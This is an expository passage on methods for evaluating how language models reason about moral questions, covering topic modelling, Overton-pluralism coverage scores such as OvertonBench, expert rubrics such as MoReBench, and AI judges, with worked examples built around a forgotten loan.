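Roberts and colleagues say there is no right number of topics, because the choice depends on how much detail the researcher wants. With two topics, answers to the loan question might divide into family and money. With ten, a topic about honesty might split into telling the truth and fear of being found out. Only the ten-topic model would show that some people worry more about getting caught than about being honest.

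Statistical fit is an unreliable guide to the number of topics. For the Reddit posts, it pointed to about 40, but several of these topics were vague and each contained more than 15% of the posts. Nguyen and colleagues used 70 instead, then merged topics with the same name and set aside three they couldn't name.

Cleaning can also change the themes. Removing common words may delete "must" and "may", which distinguish an obligation from a permission. Researchers often reduce related words to a common stem, but this doesn't always work. In the election survey, "terror" and "terrorist" ended up in separate topics. The "terror" topic missed 20% of the replies that human coders had classified as about terrorism, usually ones containing "terrorist".

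Naming topics is partly a matter of opinion. Three people independently named each of the 70 Reddit topics, and all three chose exactly the same name for only 17. Most of the differences were minor, but even small ones can matter in ethics. Nguyen and colleagues chose "race" over "racism", for example. For the loan question, naming a theme "hiding the debt" instead of "not mentioning the debt" would add a criticism to the description.

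### Checking the themes

One way to check whether a topic has a clear meaning is the word intrusion test, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009. People see the topic's most probable words along with one word from another topic, and try to find the intruder. In "honest, truth, trust, rent, tell, lie", most people should choose "rent". Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time, so if only 20% of people find the intruder, the topic probably has no clear meaning.

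Coherence scores try to measure the same quality automatically. A common one takes each pair of top words *v* and *w* and adds up

ln [(*D*(*v*, *w*) + 1) / *D*(*w*)]

*D*(*w*) is the number of answers that contain *w*, and *D*(*v*, *w*) is the number that contain both words. Suppose "honest" appears in 40 answers, of which 30 also contain "truth" and 3 also contain "rent". Pairing "honest" with "truth" adds −0.25 to the total, and pairing it with "rent" adds −2.30. A total closer to zero suggests a more coherent topic.

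Coherence scores don't always match human judgement. The biterm model scored best in Pietsch and Lessmann's study, but two experts who compared sample topics without knowing which method produced them didn't find its topics better. They also preferred a topic about reaching a large audience to one that mixed documentation with ease of use, although three of the four methods gave the mixed topic the better score.

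Researchers should also run the model several times, because different random starting points can produce different topics. Roberts and colleagues ran their immigration model 50 times and selected ten of the results, and those ten had very similar topics. Similar topics across all 50 runs would have been stronger evidence of stability, since the selection may have removed the runs that differed most.

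People can also check whether the topics fit the texts. Nguyen and colleagues showed participants new Reddit posts with the model's two best topics and two random ones. Participants chose at least one of the model's topics 88.4% of the time, and each of the random ones about 8% of the time. This is good evidence that the topics fit the posts, but participants chose from a fixed list, so it doesn't show that no other topics would have fit better.

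A stricter test is to have people code a sample without seeing the model's topics. In the election survey, the structural topic model counted 151 replies about war, and human coders counted 189. The model counted more replies about the economy than the coders did (891 versus 653), partly because the coders had several other economic categories.

Even themes that pass every check only describe the answers and don't show how good they are. "Always be honest" belongs to the same theme as a careful argument about when honesty requires speaking up. If enough people jokingly suggested burgling the brother's house, their answers would probably form a very coherent theme too.

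## Measuring how many viewpoints an answer covers

An evaluator can also use a list of the views people hold on a question to grade a single answer, by counting how many of those views it represents. An answer that scored well would explain to the borrower why some people would speak up about the loan and others would keep quiet. An answer that presents every reasonable view on the question fully achieves what researchers call Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable at a given time.

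Covering several viewpoints in each answer is a different aim from matching how common each viewpoint is in a population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A system matches the population if it gives these three answers in these proportions when many people ask, even though each person hears only one view. Under Overton pluralism, every reply presents all three views and needn't mention the percentages.

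### The coverage formula

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, express this aim as a number:

coverage = number of reasonable views the answer represents / number of reasonable views on the question

A system's overall score is its average coverage across all questions. In the weighted version, each view counts in proportion to the share of people who hold it.

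Suppose a survey about the loan finds four groups.

| View | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Remind him, because honesty requires it | 50% |
| Keep quiet, because you need the money | 30% |
| Ask whether he would like to call it a gift | 15% |
| If he ever asks, say you have already repaid it | 5% |

An answer that represents the first two views has an unweighted coverage of 2/4, or 0.5, and a weighted coverage of 0.50 + 0.30, or 0.8. An answer that represents the last three views has an unweighted coverage of 0.75 and a weighted coverage of 0.5, so weighting reverses the ranking of the two answers.

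Weighting suits a pollster, who wants to know how many people would find their view in the answer. It is harder to justify for a moral question, since a view with few supporters may have the best argument. The unweighted score, however, depends on how finely the evaluator divides the views. Suppose the evaluator splits "keep quiet" into three views (the borrower is short of money, the brother is rich, and he has forgotten) and the first answer represents them all. Its coverage rises to 4/6, or 0.67. If the evaluator splits the gift view into three instead, it falls to 2/6, or 0.33. The weighted score is 0.8 in both cases. For moral questions, it makes sense to start from the unweighted score, report the weighted one next to it, and settle the list of views before reading any answers.

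### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues applied both formulas in OvertonBench, a study of eight language models with 1,208 participants chosen to represent the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions with a short statement of their own view, then rated how well each model's answer represented it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). Participants also voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by others.

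A clustering program then grouped people who had voted alike. A group counts as covered if its members give the answer an average rating of at least 4. This rule can conflict with the paper's definition, which requires only that a majority of the people with a view feel represented. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4, so the group doesn't count as covered.

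An advantage of using votes is that participants determine who shares a view, rather than a program that compares wording. On average, people approved 85% of the statements by members of their own group and 49% of those by outsiders. Some of that gap is inevitable because the same votes determined the groups.

The models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 after an adjustment for differences between questions. DeepSeek V3 scored highest. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored lowest and was the only model that differed significantly from the average. Even if a group counted as covered when any of the eight answers satisfied it, coverage would reach only 0.69. The weighted scores were higher, at 0.43 to 0.53. But a model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

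It is hard to know how bad these scores are. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compare them with the theoretical maximum of 1, but they didn't collect ratings of answers written by a skilled human, who might also score well below 1.

The unweighted scores also give a lot of influence to very small groups. About 60 people answered each question. On the death penalty, DeepSeek R1's answer covered four of the nine groups but only 6.6% of the participants. That is about four people, so each of these groups must have had a single member. GPT-4.1's answer covered three groups containing 41% of the participants, but its unweighted coverage was lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.44 for DeepSeek R1. On gay conversion therapy, two groups contained 82% of the participants, and the figures imply that the other 11 groups had one member each. The program could set the minimum group size to one, three or five, and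 ruling out one would presumably have prevented these single-member groups.

Only some of OvertonBench's 60 questions are moral. Fifteen are political, on subjects such as tariffs, gun control and the death penalty, and some of these are also moral questions. The other 45 come from a collection of questions about values. About 15 of those concern right and wrong, depending on where one draws the line, such as whether a person with no money may steal from a supermarket to survive. One question asks how to approach a friend who is late in repaying £100, which is almost the loan question from the lender's side. The rest cover topics such as working from home and whether aliens exist.

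The paper gives no separate score for the moral questions, and the models' ranking on them could be quite different. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions and the second lowest on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 had the lowest on the political questions and the highest on the others.

### Replacing the participants with a model

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether an AI model could stand in for the participants. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted each person's rating of an answer from their written view and their ratings of the other seven answers. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other ratings was almost as accurate, with an error of 0.70.

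The main result is a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores on the 15 political questions, where 1 means an identical ranking. The researchers replaced the human ratings of one model at a time and kept those of the other seven, so much of the agreement was built in. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Most of the difference comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked second to last and Gemini ranked first. Without it, the correlation is about 0.68. The automated version may help a developer compare one new model with several that people have already rated, but these results are weak evidence that it can rank a set of new models.

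### Other places to find the views

OvertonBench needs about 60 participants for every question. Taking the views from existing discussions is cheaper. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called PluralEval, using about 1,200 Reddit threads from r/AmItheAsshole and two forums on politics and economics. The method breaks the comments into single opinions, then groups and summarises them. An AI judge decides which of the summaries a model's answer expresses.

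Coverage fell when users revealed their beliefs, because the models left out opposing views. A borrower who writes "I don't think I need to tell him" may get fewer reasons for telling him, although this borrower probably needs them most. On r/AmItheAsshole, GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying the more popular of two opinions also fell, from 77.4% to 71.2%.

Peer reviewers asked how reliable the AI judge was. Mundada and colleagues replied that it had agreed with people on 80% of 100 test pairs, and that most of its errors were lenient, such as accepting an opinion on the same topic that differed subtly from the one in the summary. They argue that comparisons between models remain sound because the leniency applies to every model. This holds only if the leniency helps every model equally, and models that write vaguely may benefit more. The reviewers also wanted evidence that people perceive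 high-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues hadn't tested this, and pointed out that raters would first have to know all the views.

In PluralEval, the researchers told each model to give a set number of opinions, such as ten, in one reply. The scores therefore measure how many views a model can list on request, which may be far more than it mentions when someone just wants advice.

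Another approach identifies viewpoints by how people combine their points. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) grouped the sentences of online book reviews by the point they made, then grouped whole reviews by their mix of points, calling each type of mix a latent perspective. When Gemini 2.5 wrote reviews in the role of many different people, it made about 98% of the points that human reviewers made but represented only 34% of their perspectives. Across all the models and prompts, coverage of perspectives ranged from 28.5% to 51.6%, compared with 97.6% for a separate set of human reviews. Similarly, a hundred answers about the loan could all mention honesty and need but weigh them the same way. The exact percentages depend on the researchers' choice to divide each book's reviews into five perspectives.

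Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, treat each human response as a separate item to cover instead of grouping the views. A response counts as covered if the embedding of at least one model output is close enough to its own. Their tasks were thinking of new uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. Average model coverage was between 0.35 and 0.47, depending on the task, while an equally large sample of other people reached about 0.89. This human benchmark makes the scores much easier to interpret than those of OvertonBench.

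Yang and colleagues also measured the share of the models' outputs that resembled any human response. When they made the models' word choices more random, coverage on the object task rose from 0.21 to 0.50, but this share fell from 97% to 92%. Using embeddings is a drawback for moral questions, because an answer with one verdict may count as covering an answer with the opposite verdict.

Both studies measure coverage across many texts, so they can't show how many views a single reader sees. Neither used moral questions. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) scores single answers by having a program judge how many values from a prepared list each one reflects. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried a similar method first but abandoned it because it failed on long texts and on sentences with several claims.

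### Deciding when two statements are the same view

Wherever the views come from, a person or a program has to decide when two statements express the same view. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They took 762 opinions from the debate site Kialo and had GPT-4o write five versions of each in the style of Reddit comments. They then combined several versions into each test paragraph and asked 12 models to count the distinct opinions in it. One paragraph contained eight passages about schools but only four distinct opinions. Half of the passages were versions of the claim that enforced conformity harms pupils' mental health.

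The best model gave the right number of viewpoints only 36.2% of the time. People were right only 44.0% of the time, and their average error was slightly larger than that of the model with the smallest average error. On the 47 paragraphs that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high and 24.6% were too low. These were the hardest of 500 paragraphs, so the models may not overcount as often on the rest. The official number reflects how Kialo's users divided each debate, and other careful readers might divide it differently.

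An AI judge that overcounts views will favour repetitive answers. It might count "be honest", "tell the truth" and "don't deceive him" as three views. The evaluator can limit this by counting each view on the list only once.

Nie and colleagues found another weakness when they asked the models which side a mixed paragraph favoured overall. Of the 34 paragraphs that every model misjudged, 20 conceded a point to one side and then argued for the other. Answer R has the same structure, granting that the borrower needs the money before recommending honesty, so a judge that makes this mistake could take it for an argument for keeping quiet. Even a judge that classifies R correctly needs a rule for what counts as representing a view. R fairly states the argument based on the borrower's need, but people who would keep quiet may not feel represented by an answer that rejects their conclusion.

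### Lists and false balance

The main objection to coverage is that a thoughtless answer can get a high score. An answer that spent one sentence on each of the four views about the loan would have perfect coverage, but it wouldn't help the borrower choose between them.

Some methods prevent empty answers from scoring well. In *More Is Not More* (2026), the instructions for extracting opinions from a text exclude hedges such as "There are many perspectives". OvertonBench participants can give a low rating to an answer that mentions their view without explaining it. But neither safeguard rewards an answer for weighing the views.

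Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models by rewarding them for covering the views on a reference list and for keeping those views distinct. The models had to put each view on its own line, beginning "In the perspective of", and add a summary. Training raised the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model on an automatic test of coverage from 16.6 to 46.7, higher than that of a 20-billion-parameter model. A gain this large in a model this small probably comes more from learning to list views than from better moral judgement. Evaluators who measure coverage should therefore give a separate mark for how well an answer weighs the views.

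Coverage can also reward false balance, which means presenting views as equally well supported when they aren't. Suppose 61 people consider whether the borrower may break into the brother's house to destroy the record of the loan, and 60 of them say no. An answer that only says no covers one of two views, so its unweighted coverage is 0.5. Adding an argument for the break-in would double its score. Weighting each view by the share of people who hold it nearly solves this problem, because the original answer then scores 0.98. But weighting doesn't help when an indefensible view is popular. If 40% of a population shared a prejudice against some group, an answer that left it out could score at most 0.6.

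OvertonBench avoids the clearest cases because it excludes political questions on which nearly everyone agreed. However, its formula counts reasonable views, and nobody checked whether each group's view was reasonable. It cites Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A group with only one member fails the second test, and nobody applied the first, so its view hasn't been shown to be reasonable. The second test also wouldn't exclude a widespread prejudice.

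### Who decides which views are defensible

Defenders of coverage can reply that it should apply only to defensible views. Wu and Bodhwani describe the target of Overton pluralism as a set of views that people have confirmed are relevant or defensible. An evaluator could have a panel screen the list of views first, then report two figures for each answer: the share of the defensible views it represents, and the share of its views that are defensible. *DOCKET* (2026) uses a similar pair of figures to compare AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with the public's comments, but its second figure measures only whether real people made the same points as the AI.

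Suppose the panel rejects the fourth view about the loan, which is to lie about having repaid it. The answer that represents the first two views covers two of the three defensible views, or 0.67, and both of its views are defensible. The answer that lists all four still has perfect coverage, but only three of its four views are defensible, so its second figure drops to 0.75.

This makes the result depend on the panel. In the earlier screening example, 7 of 20 people thought that someone could defend telling the brother that the loan was already repaid. Requiring support from half the panel would exclude this view, while requiring only a third would keep it on the list and bring the first answer's coverage back down to 0.5.

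No choice of panel is obviously right. Members of the public may share a prejudice, and professional ethicists disagree with one another. A developer that screens the views itself could remove the ones it finds inconvenient. Human rights, which the developers of Delphi used as a standard, rule out some views but offer little guidance about a forgotten loan. The panel's location also matters, since a view that most Americans find reasonable may seem indefensible elsewhere, and vice versa. Wu and Bodhwani found only four studies that measured Overton pluralism against the views of a real population, and none of them compared countries or groups within a country.

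A panel can also exclude a view that later generations accept. The evaluator can invite outsiders to challenge the panel, as when screening questions, and can also publish the rejected views and report each score with and without them. Readers can then see how much the scores depend on the panel's decisions.

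## Grading against a checklist of criteria

A rubric replaces the reference answer with a checklist. Experts list what good reasoning about a question should include or avoid, and give each criterion a weight. A grader then marks each criterion yes or no. Answers with different wording, and often different verdicts, can earn full marks. Unlike a list of viewpoints, a rubric can also give credit for explaining why one consideration outweighs another.

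### A rubric for the loan question

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Recognises that the money still belongs to the brother | +3 |
| 2. Takes the borrower's shortage of money into account | +2 |
| 3. Names a missing fact that could change the advice, such as whether repaying would leave too little for rent | +2 |
| 4. Recommends lying to the brother about the loan | −3 |

An answer earns points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids, so the maximum is 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 10. Answer R acknowledges that the borrower needs the money but says to tell the brother and ask for time to pay. It meets the first two criteria, misses the third and avoids the fourth, so it earns 3 + 2 + 0 + 3 = 8 points, or 80%.

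An answer with the opposite verdict can also earn 8 points: "The debt still stands, and you must admit it if he asks. But you are short and he is well off, so keep quiet for now." Answer Q, which only says not to tell the brother, earns 3 points for not recommending a lie. A grader who counts silence as a lie would give it 0, so the fourth criterion should say whether silence is a lie.

### How experts wrote the rubrics for MoReBench

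*MoReBench* applies this method to 1,000 dilemmas, with 23,018 criteria in total. In 58.6% of the dilemmas, a person wants advice, and in the rest, an AI system has to decide what to do. The dilemmas come from two earlier collections and from published ethics cases, and the researchers used a language model to make some of them harder.

The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of whom had doctorates. An expert wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, gave each one a weight from −3 to +3, and assigned it to one of five dimensions.

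| Dimension | What it covers | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Noticing the relevant considerations and assumptions | 38.6% |
| Logical process | Explaining how the considerations interact | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | Clarifying the options and what they involve | 16.1% |
| Clear process | Reasoning clearly and systematically | 13.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

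A second expert then split criteria that tested two things at once, merged duplicates and removed any that relied on claims many moral philosophers reject. The research team checked the result.

Writing good criteria is hard even with this much review. In one published example, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue to the summit when a climber, Alex, shows early signs of altitude sickness. The rubric has 20 criteria worth a total of 51 points. A single sentence that weighs Alex's safety against the research could satisfy three of them, worth 9 points together. Another criterion gives 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, but the scenario calls Alex the most reliable, so a strict grader could mark down an accurate answer.

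*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) found that redundant rubrics had 7.3 extra criteria on average, but the criteria were still relevant to the task. Someone who checked them one at a time might therefore miss the overlap.

### A scoring formula that doesn't work as printed

*MoReBench* is meant to give 100 to an answer that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one, and 0 to an answer that does the reverse. The paper prints this formula:

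score = Σ sgn(*p*) × *r* × *p* / Σ |*p*|

Here *p* is a criterion's weight, sgn(*p*) is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, and *r* is +1 if the answer fulfils the criterion and −1 if it doesn't. Because sgn(*p*) × *p* is always positive, the formula rewards an answer for fulfilling bad criteria as well as good ones. Answer R would get (3 + 2 − 2 − 3) / 10 = 0. If it also recommended lying, its score would rise to (3 + 2 − 2 + 3) / 10 = 0.6.

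The researchers probably meant *r* to be +1 when an answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one. R would then get (3 + 2 − 2 + 3) / 10 = 0.6 on a scale from −1 to +1. Adding 1 and halving the result gives 0.80, the same 80% as before. The published results fit this weighted percentage. GPT-5's overall score, for example, is 61.3, which would be about 0.23 on that scale.

The appendix explains why the researchers gave credit for avoiding faults. HealthBench, a similar test of medical advice, divides an answer's points by the positive weights alone. On the loan rubric, a blank page would then get 0, and an answer that only told the borrower to lie would get −3/7. Clipping negative scores to 0 would give both answers the same score. The weighted percentage gives the blank page 30% and the lie 0%. The drawback is that a blank page gets any points. Negative criteria make up about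 a tenth of the total weight in *MoReBench*, so a model that said nothing would score about 10.

### Correcting for length

Longer answers have more chances to meet criteria. *MoReBench* therefore also reports a length-corrected score:

corrected score = average score × 1,000 / average length in characters

Correcting scores for length can reverse a ranking. The researchers mainly graded thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. GPT-5's traces scored 61.3 and averaged 3,895 characters, which gives a corrected score of 15.7. Claude Opus 4.1's traces scored 50.9 but averaged 1,272 characters, which gives a corrected score of 40.0, the highest of any model.

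Dividing by length penalises long answers too heavily. A model that doubles the length of its answers has to double its raw score to keep the same corrected score, which is impossible if it already scores above 50. Dividing by length also inflates the scores of very short answers. A model that replied "No." to every dilemma would get about 10 points for avoiding faults, and its corrected score would be over 3,000. It would be fairer to give every model the same word limit, or to compare only answers of similar length.

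### Whether higher scores mean better reasoning

To test its rubrics on human writing, *MoReBench* had six experts write essays of low, medium and high quality on 30 dilemmas. Each essay was about 500 words long and supported a randomly assigned conclusion. The paper reports that scores differed significantly between the three levels.

This is evidence that the rubrics can detect poor reasoning, but the test was fairly easy. For the low-quality essays, the experts followed instructions to ignore important considerations and overlook many of the people affected. A rubric that only counted considerations could distinguish these essays from good ones. A harder test would compare two essays that mention the same considerations but differ in how well they weigh them.

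Five other experts wrote high-quality essays for the opposite conclusions. Their essays averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first group's high-quality essays, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). *MoReBench* concludes that its rubrics don't favour either conclusion.

However, this comparison could miss a strong bias, because the first group's conclusions were random. Suppose every rubric gave 0.64 to essays for the more cautious option and 0.44 to essays for the bolder one. Each group would have written about half of the cautious essays, so both groups would average about 0.54. To detect the bias, the researchers would have to sort the essays by conclusion or look at the score gap between the two essays on each dilemma.

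The scale of these averages is also unclear. If 0.53 means 53% of the weighted points, the experts' best essays did much worse than the models' final answers, which averaged 72.3%. If 0.53 is on the scale from −1 to +1, it equals about 77%, and the essays did slightly better than the models. The models' answers were longer, at about 4,900 characters, compared with roughly 3,000 for a 500-word essay.

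Yes-or-no criteria don't eliminate disagreement between graders. In *MoReBench*, two experts independently marked 7,176 combinations of answer and criterion, and an AI judge did the rest of the grading. The paper reports the experts' agreement as a kappa of 0.75, but it also reports a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no") of about 0.75. When two graders say yes equally often, a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.88, and a macro-F1 of 0.75 corresponds to a kappa of only 0.50. The experts' agreement may therefore have been only moderate.

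Results from elsewhere are less encouraging. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested whether better outputs got higher rubric scores. When two outputs scored differently on an individual criterion, the better one more often had the higher score. For total scores, however, no comparison between two quality levels differed significantly from chance after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What the models scored

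*MoReBench* tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 500 of the dilemmas. Their thinking traces scored 55.0 on average and their final answers 72.3. Scale AI, whose researchers helped create the benchmark, emphasises that the traces satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for harmless outcomes but only 47.9% of those for logical process. Final answers satisfied 85.1% and 64.9%, which narrows the gap from 33 percentage points to 20. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the criteria for harmless outcomes are easier to meet, since an answer can satisfy a prohibition by saying nothing.

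Thinking traces are a poor basis for comparing models because some companies release only summaries of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces scored 36.1, while its final answers scored 74.3. The borrower would probably read only the final answer anyway.

Traces are more useful for testing whether a model's reasoning affects its verdict. The researchers replaced the thinking of three models with an expert's essay. When the essay argued against the model's original choice, the model changed its choice in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 1% to 10% when the essay supported that choice. This shows that the models follow reasoning placed in their traces, but the traces they write themselves may still omit some of what influenced them.

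Larger models often scored no better than smaller ones. GPT-5-mini's traces scored 64.0, compared with 61.3 for GPT-5. *MoReBench* suggests that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. GPT-5-mini's traces were also about 15% longer, which may have raised their score.

### Asking models to write the rubrics

Zhu and Lazar think these results underestimate the models, partly because leading models' own rubrics captured 84% to 89% of the experts' points. But a model that writes "Explains why need doesn't cancel the debt" in its rubric gets credit for that point without having to give the explanation.

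Zhu and Lazar also compared the experts' rubrics with those of 11 models and counted the points that appeared only in the experts' rubrics or only in the models'. They used 100 dilemmas on which the experts seemed to have the most points of their own. Even so, the models' rubrics had 5,748 points that the experts' lacked, while the experts' had 2,542 that the models' lacked, a ratio of 2.26 to 1.

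Most of the models' advantage came from general advice about reasoning, such as distinguishing facts from assumptions or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the models had 1,448 and the experts 1,330, a ratio of 1.09. On this evidence, the models notice about as many substantive considerations as the experts. GPT-5.4, whose rubrics had by far the highest ratio, at 4.44, also helped decide which points were unique.

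### Too narrow or too easy

Zhu and Lazar attribute much of the models' shortfall to overly narrow criteria. Under the instructions for *MoReBench*, a criterion should fit most good answers, not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted or replaced. Together they changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

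| Model | Original rubrics | Rewritten rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 are newer than the models in the original test, but developers have since released stronger ones.

Some of the original criteria were clearly too demanding. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which an expert's criterion and a model's criterion covered the same or a similar point, then graded the same answer against both. The answers met the expert's criterion 81.4% of the time and the model's 89.4%. The experts had often added a qualification, such as "honestly", or combined two requirements in one criterion.

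But a rewrite can also remove too much. Consider three versions of a criterion for the loan question:

- "Argues that hiding the debt would betray the brother's trust"
- "Considers how each choice would affect the brothers' relationship"
- "Considers the consequences"

Only answers that favour telling the brother are likely to meet the first version. Good answers on either side can meet the second, and almost any answer meets the third. The instructions for *MoReBench* also say that criteria should be "highly specific" to the case, and the second version meets both requirements.

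Gemma 3 4B's score is the main reason to suspect that the rewritten rubrics are too easy. The model has only about 4 billion parameters, yet it scored 89.0, slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro. The range of scores across all 13 models also shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6.

This problem existed before the rewriting, however. On the original rubrics, Gemma was within 0.6 points of GPT-5.4, and Qwen 3.5 9B, another small model, was 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.4. The original rubrics did separate some weaker models from the rest. Four other small models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B, scored between 53.5 and 58.4 on a sample of 100 dilemmas. Zhu and Lazar's comparison of original and rewritten rubrics doesn't include those four, so it can't show whether the rewritten rubrics still separate them.

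Both criticisms are probably right. The experts' criteria were partly too narrow, and the rewritten ones are so easy to meet that they can't rank these models reliably. To test directly whether the rewritten rubrics are too easy, one could use them to regrade the experts' low-, medium- and high-quality essays. If the low-quality essays also scored close to 90, the rubrics would measure very little. If those essays scored much lower, the models' high scores would be more impressive.

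Those essays could also show which criteria are worth keeping. If 90% of the high-quality essays meet a criterion but only 30% of the low-quality ones do, it is useful for ranking answers. If the figures are 95% and 90%, it hardly helps with ranking, but it can still serve as a minimum standard. For example, every answer to the loan question should avoid recommending a lie.

### Who writes the criteria

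A rubric can allow either verdict and still reflect its writers' moral views. In the Himalayan example, an answer loses 3 points if it claims one option is universally correct. Someone who believes no research is ever worth risking a life would lose those points for stating a view that many people find defensible.

The weights can also change how answers rank. On the loan rubric, an answer that mentions only the brother's ownership earns 6 points, and one that mentions only the borrower's need earns 5. If an expert gave need a weight of 3 and ownership a weight of 2, the ranking would reverse. Evaluators can check how much the weights affect the results by also reporting the scores with equal weights.

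About 83% of the experts came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and nearly three-quarters were men. *MoReBench* acknowledges that most were from Western countries and suggests similar studies in other cultures. An expert who grew up in a family that shared its money might give the brother's ownership less weight or leave it out.

A more varied group of experts would still miss some considerations. Suppose an answer points out that the money also belongs to the brother's wife, who may not have forgotten the loan. The loan rubric gives no credit for this, although it may be the most useful point in the answer. The evaluator can ask graders to flag relevant points that aren't in the rubric, have a panel decide which to add, and then regrade every answer with the revised version.

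Another way to handle disagreement is to write a separate rubric for each moral theory. *MoReBench-Theory* does this with 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. For the loan question, an answer might earn credit under a Kantian rubric for addressing whether the borrower could want everyone to hide forgotten debts, and under a utilitarian one for addressing which choice is best overall for everyone affected. The table shows the average scores of the same 14 models.

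| Theory | What it asks about an act | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian deontology | Could everyone act on the same principle? | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | Does it produce the most overall good? | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Scanlonian contractualism | Does it follow principles that no one could reasonably reject? | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Aristotelian virtue ethics | Would a person of good character do it? | 58.0 | 73.5 |
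| Gauthierian contractarianism | Would self-interested bargainers agree to rules that allow it? | 56.7 | 68.8 |

*MoReBench* suggests that models do best on Kantian and utilitarian reasoning because those theories are common in academic writing or because of how developers train the models. But each theory had its own dilemmas and rubrics, so the ones for these two theories may have been easier. Testing all five theories on the same 30 dilemmas would remove differences in the dilemmas but not in the rubrics. A high score also shows that a model can apply a theory, not that the theory gives good advice.

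### Listing points without weighing them

With rubrics, as with coverage scores, a list of considerations can score higher than a real argument. For example, this answer to the loan question meets all three positive criteria and avoids the negative one, so it scores 10 out of 10: "The money is still his, but you are short. It also matters whether repaying would leave enough for rent. Only you can decide." Answer R scores only 8, although it gives a recommendation and a reason for it.

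Labelling some criteria "logical process" doesn't necessarily fix this. Seven criteria in the Himalayan rubric have that label, and each requires the answer to mention or question a possible consequence, such as losing grant funding. None concerns which consideration matters more. If other rubrics are similar, the 47.9% for logical process partly measures how often models failed to mention a consequence that an expert had in mind.

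For the loan question, the evaluator could add a fifth criterion, "Explains why one consideration outweighs another", with a weight of +3. R meets it by appealing to the brother's ownership and trust, so its score becomes 11/13, or 85%. The list gets 10/13, or 77%.

A strict yes-or-no grader checking for an explanation would have to accept "Honesty matters more because honesty is important", which technically gives one. The evaluator could require a good explanation, but graders would then have to decide what makes an explanation good. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that current rubrics can't establish whether an answer's recommendation follows from its reasons, or whether its approach to the case is reasonable.

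## Using an AI model as the grader

Rubrics, coverage scores and verdict categories all require reading every answer. Evaluators often give that work to an AI judge, which can grade thousands of answers for far less money than human raters. Checking a few grades against an answer key would reveal the judge's mistakes, but contested moral questions have no answer key, so a biased grade can look just like a reasonable opinion.

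### Ratings, choices and panels

An AI judge can rate each answer separately, choose between two answers or rank a whole set. Fan and colleagues measured how closely each format agreed with human rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of answer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On 683 questions in Chinese, separate ratings had an average tau of 0.33, which means they matched the human order for about two pairs in three. Choices between two answers scored 0.39 and full rankings 0.41, while BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore scored 0.13 to 0.15. Separate ratings also did worst of the three formats on the other three collections of questions.

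Ratings require far fewer judgments than pairwise choices, though. Ten answers need ten ratings but 45 choices, or 90 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A judge may also rate Answer P higher than Answer R but pick R when it sees both. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) attributes such conflicts to single ratings, because they rely on the judge's poorly calibrated internal scale, while a choice gives it another answer to compare with.

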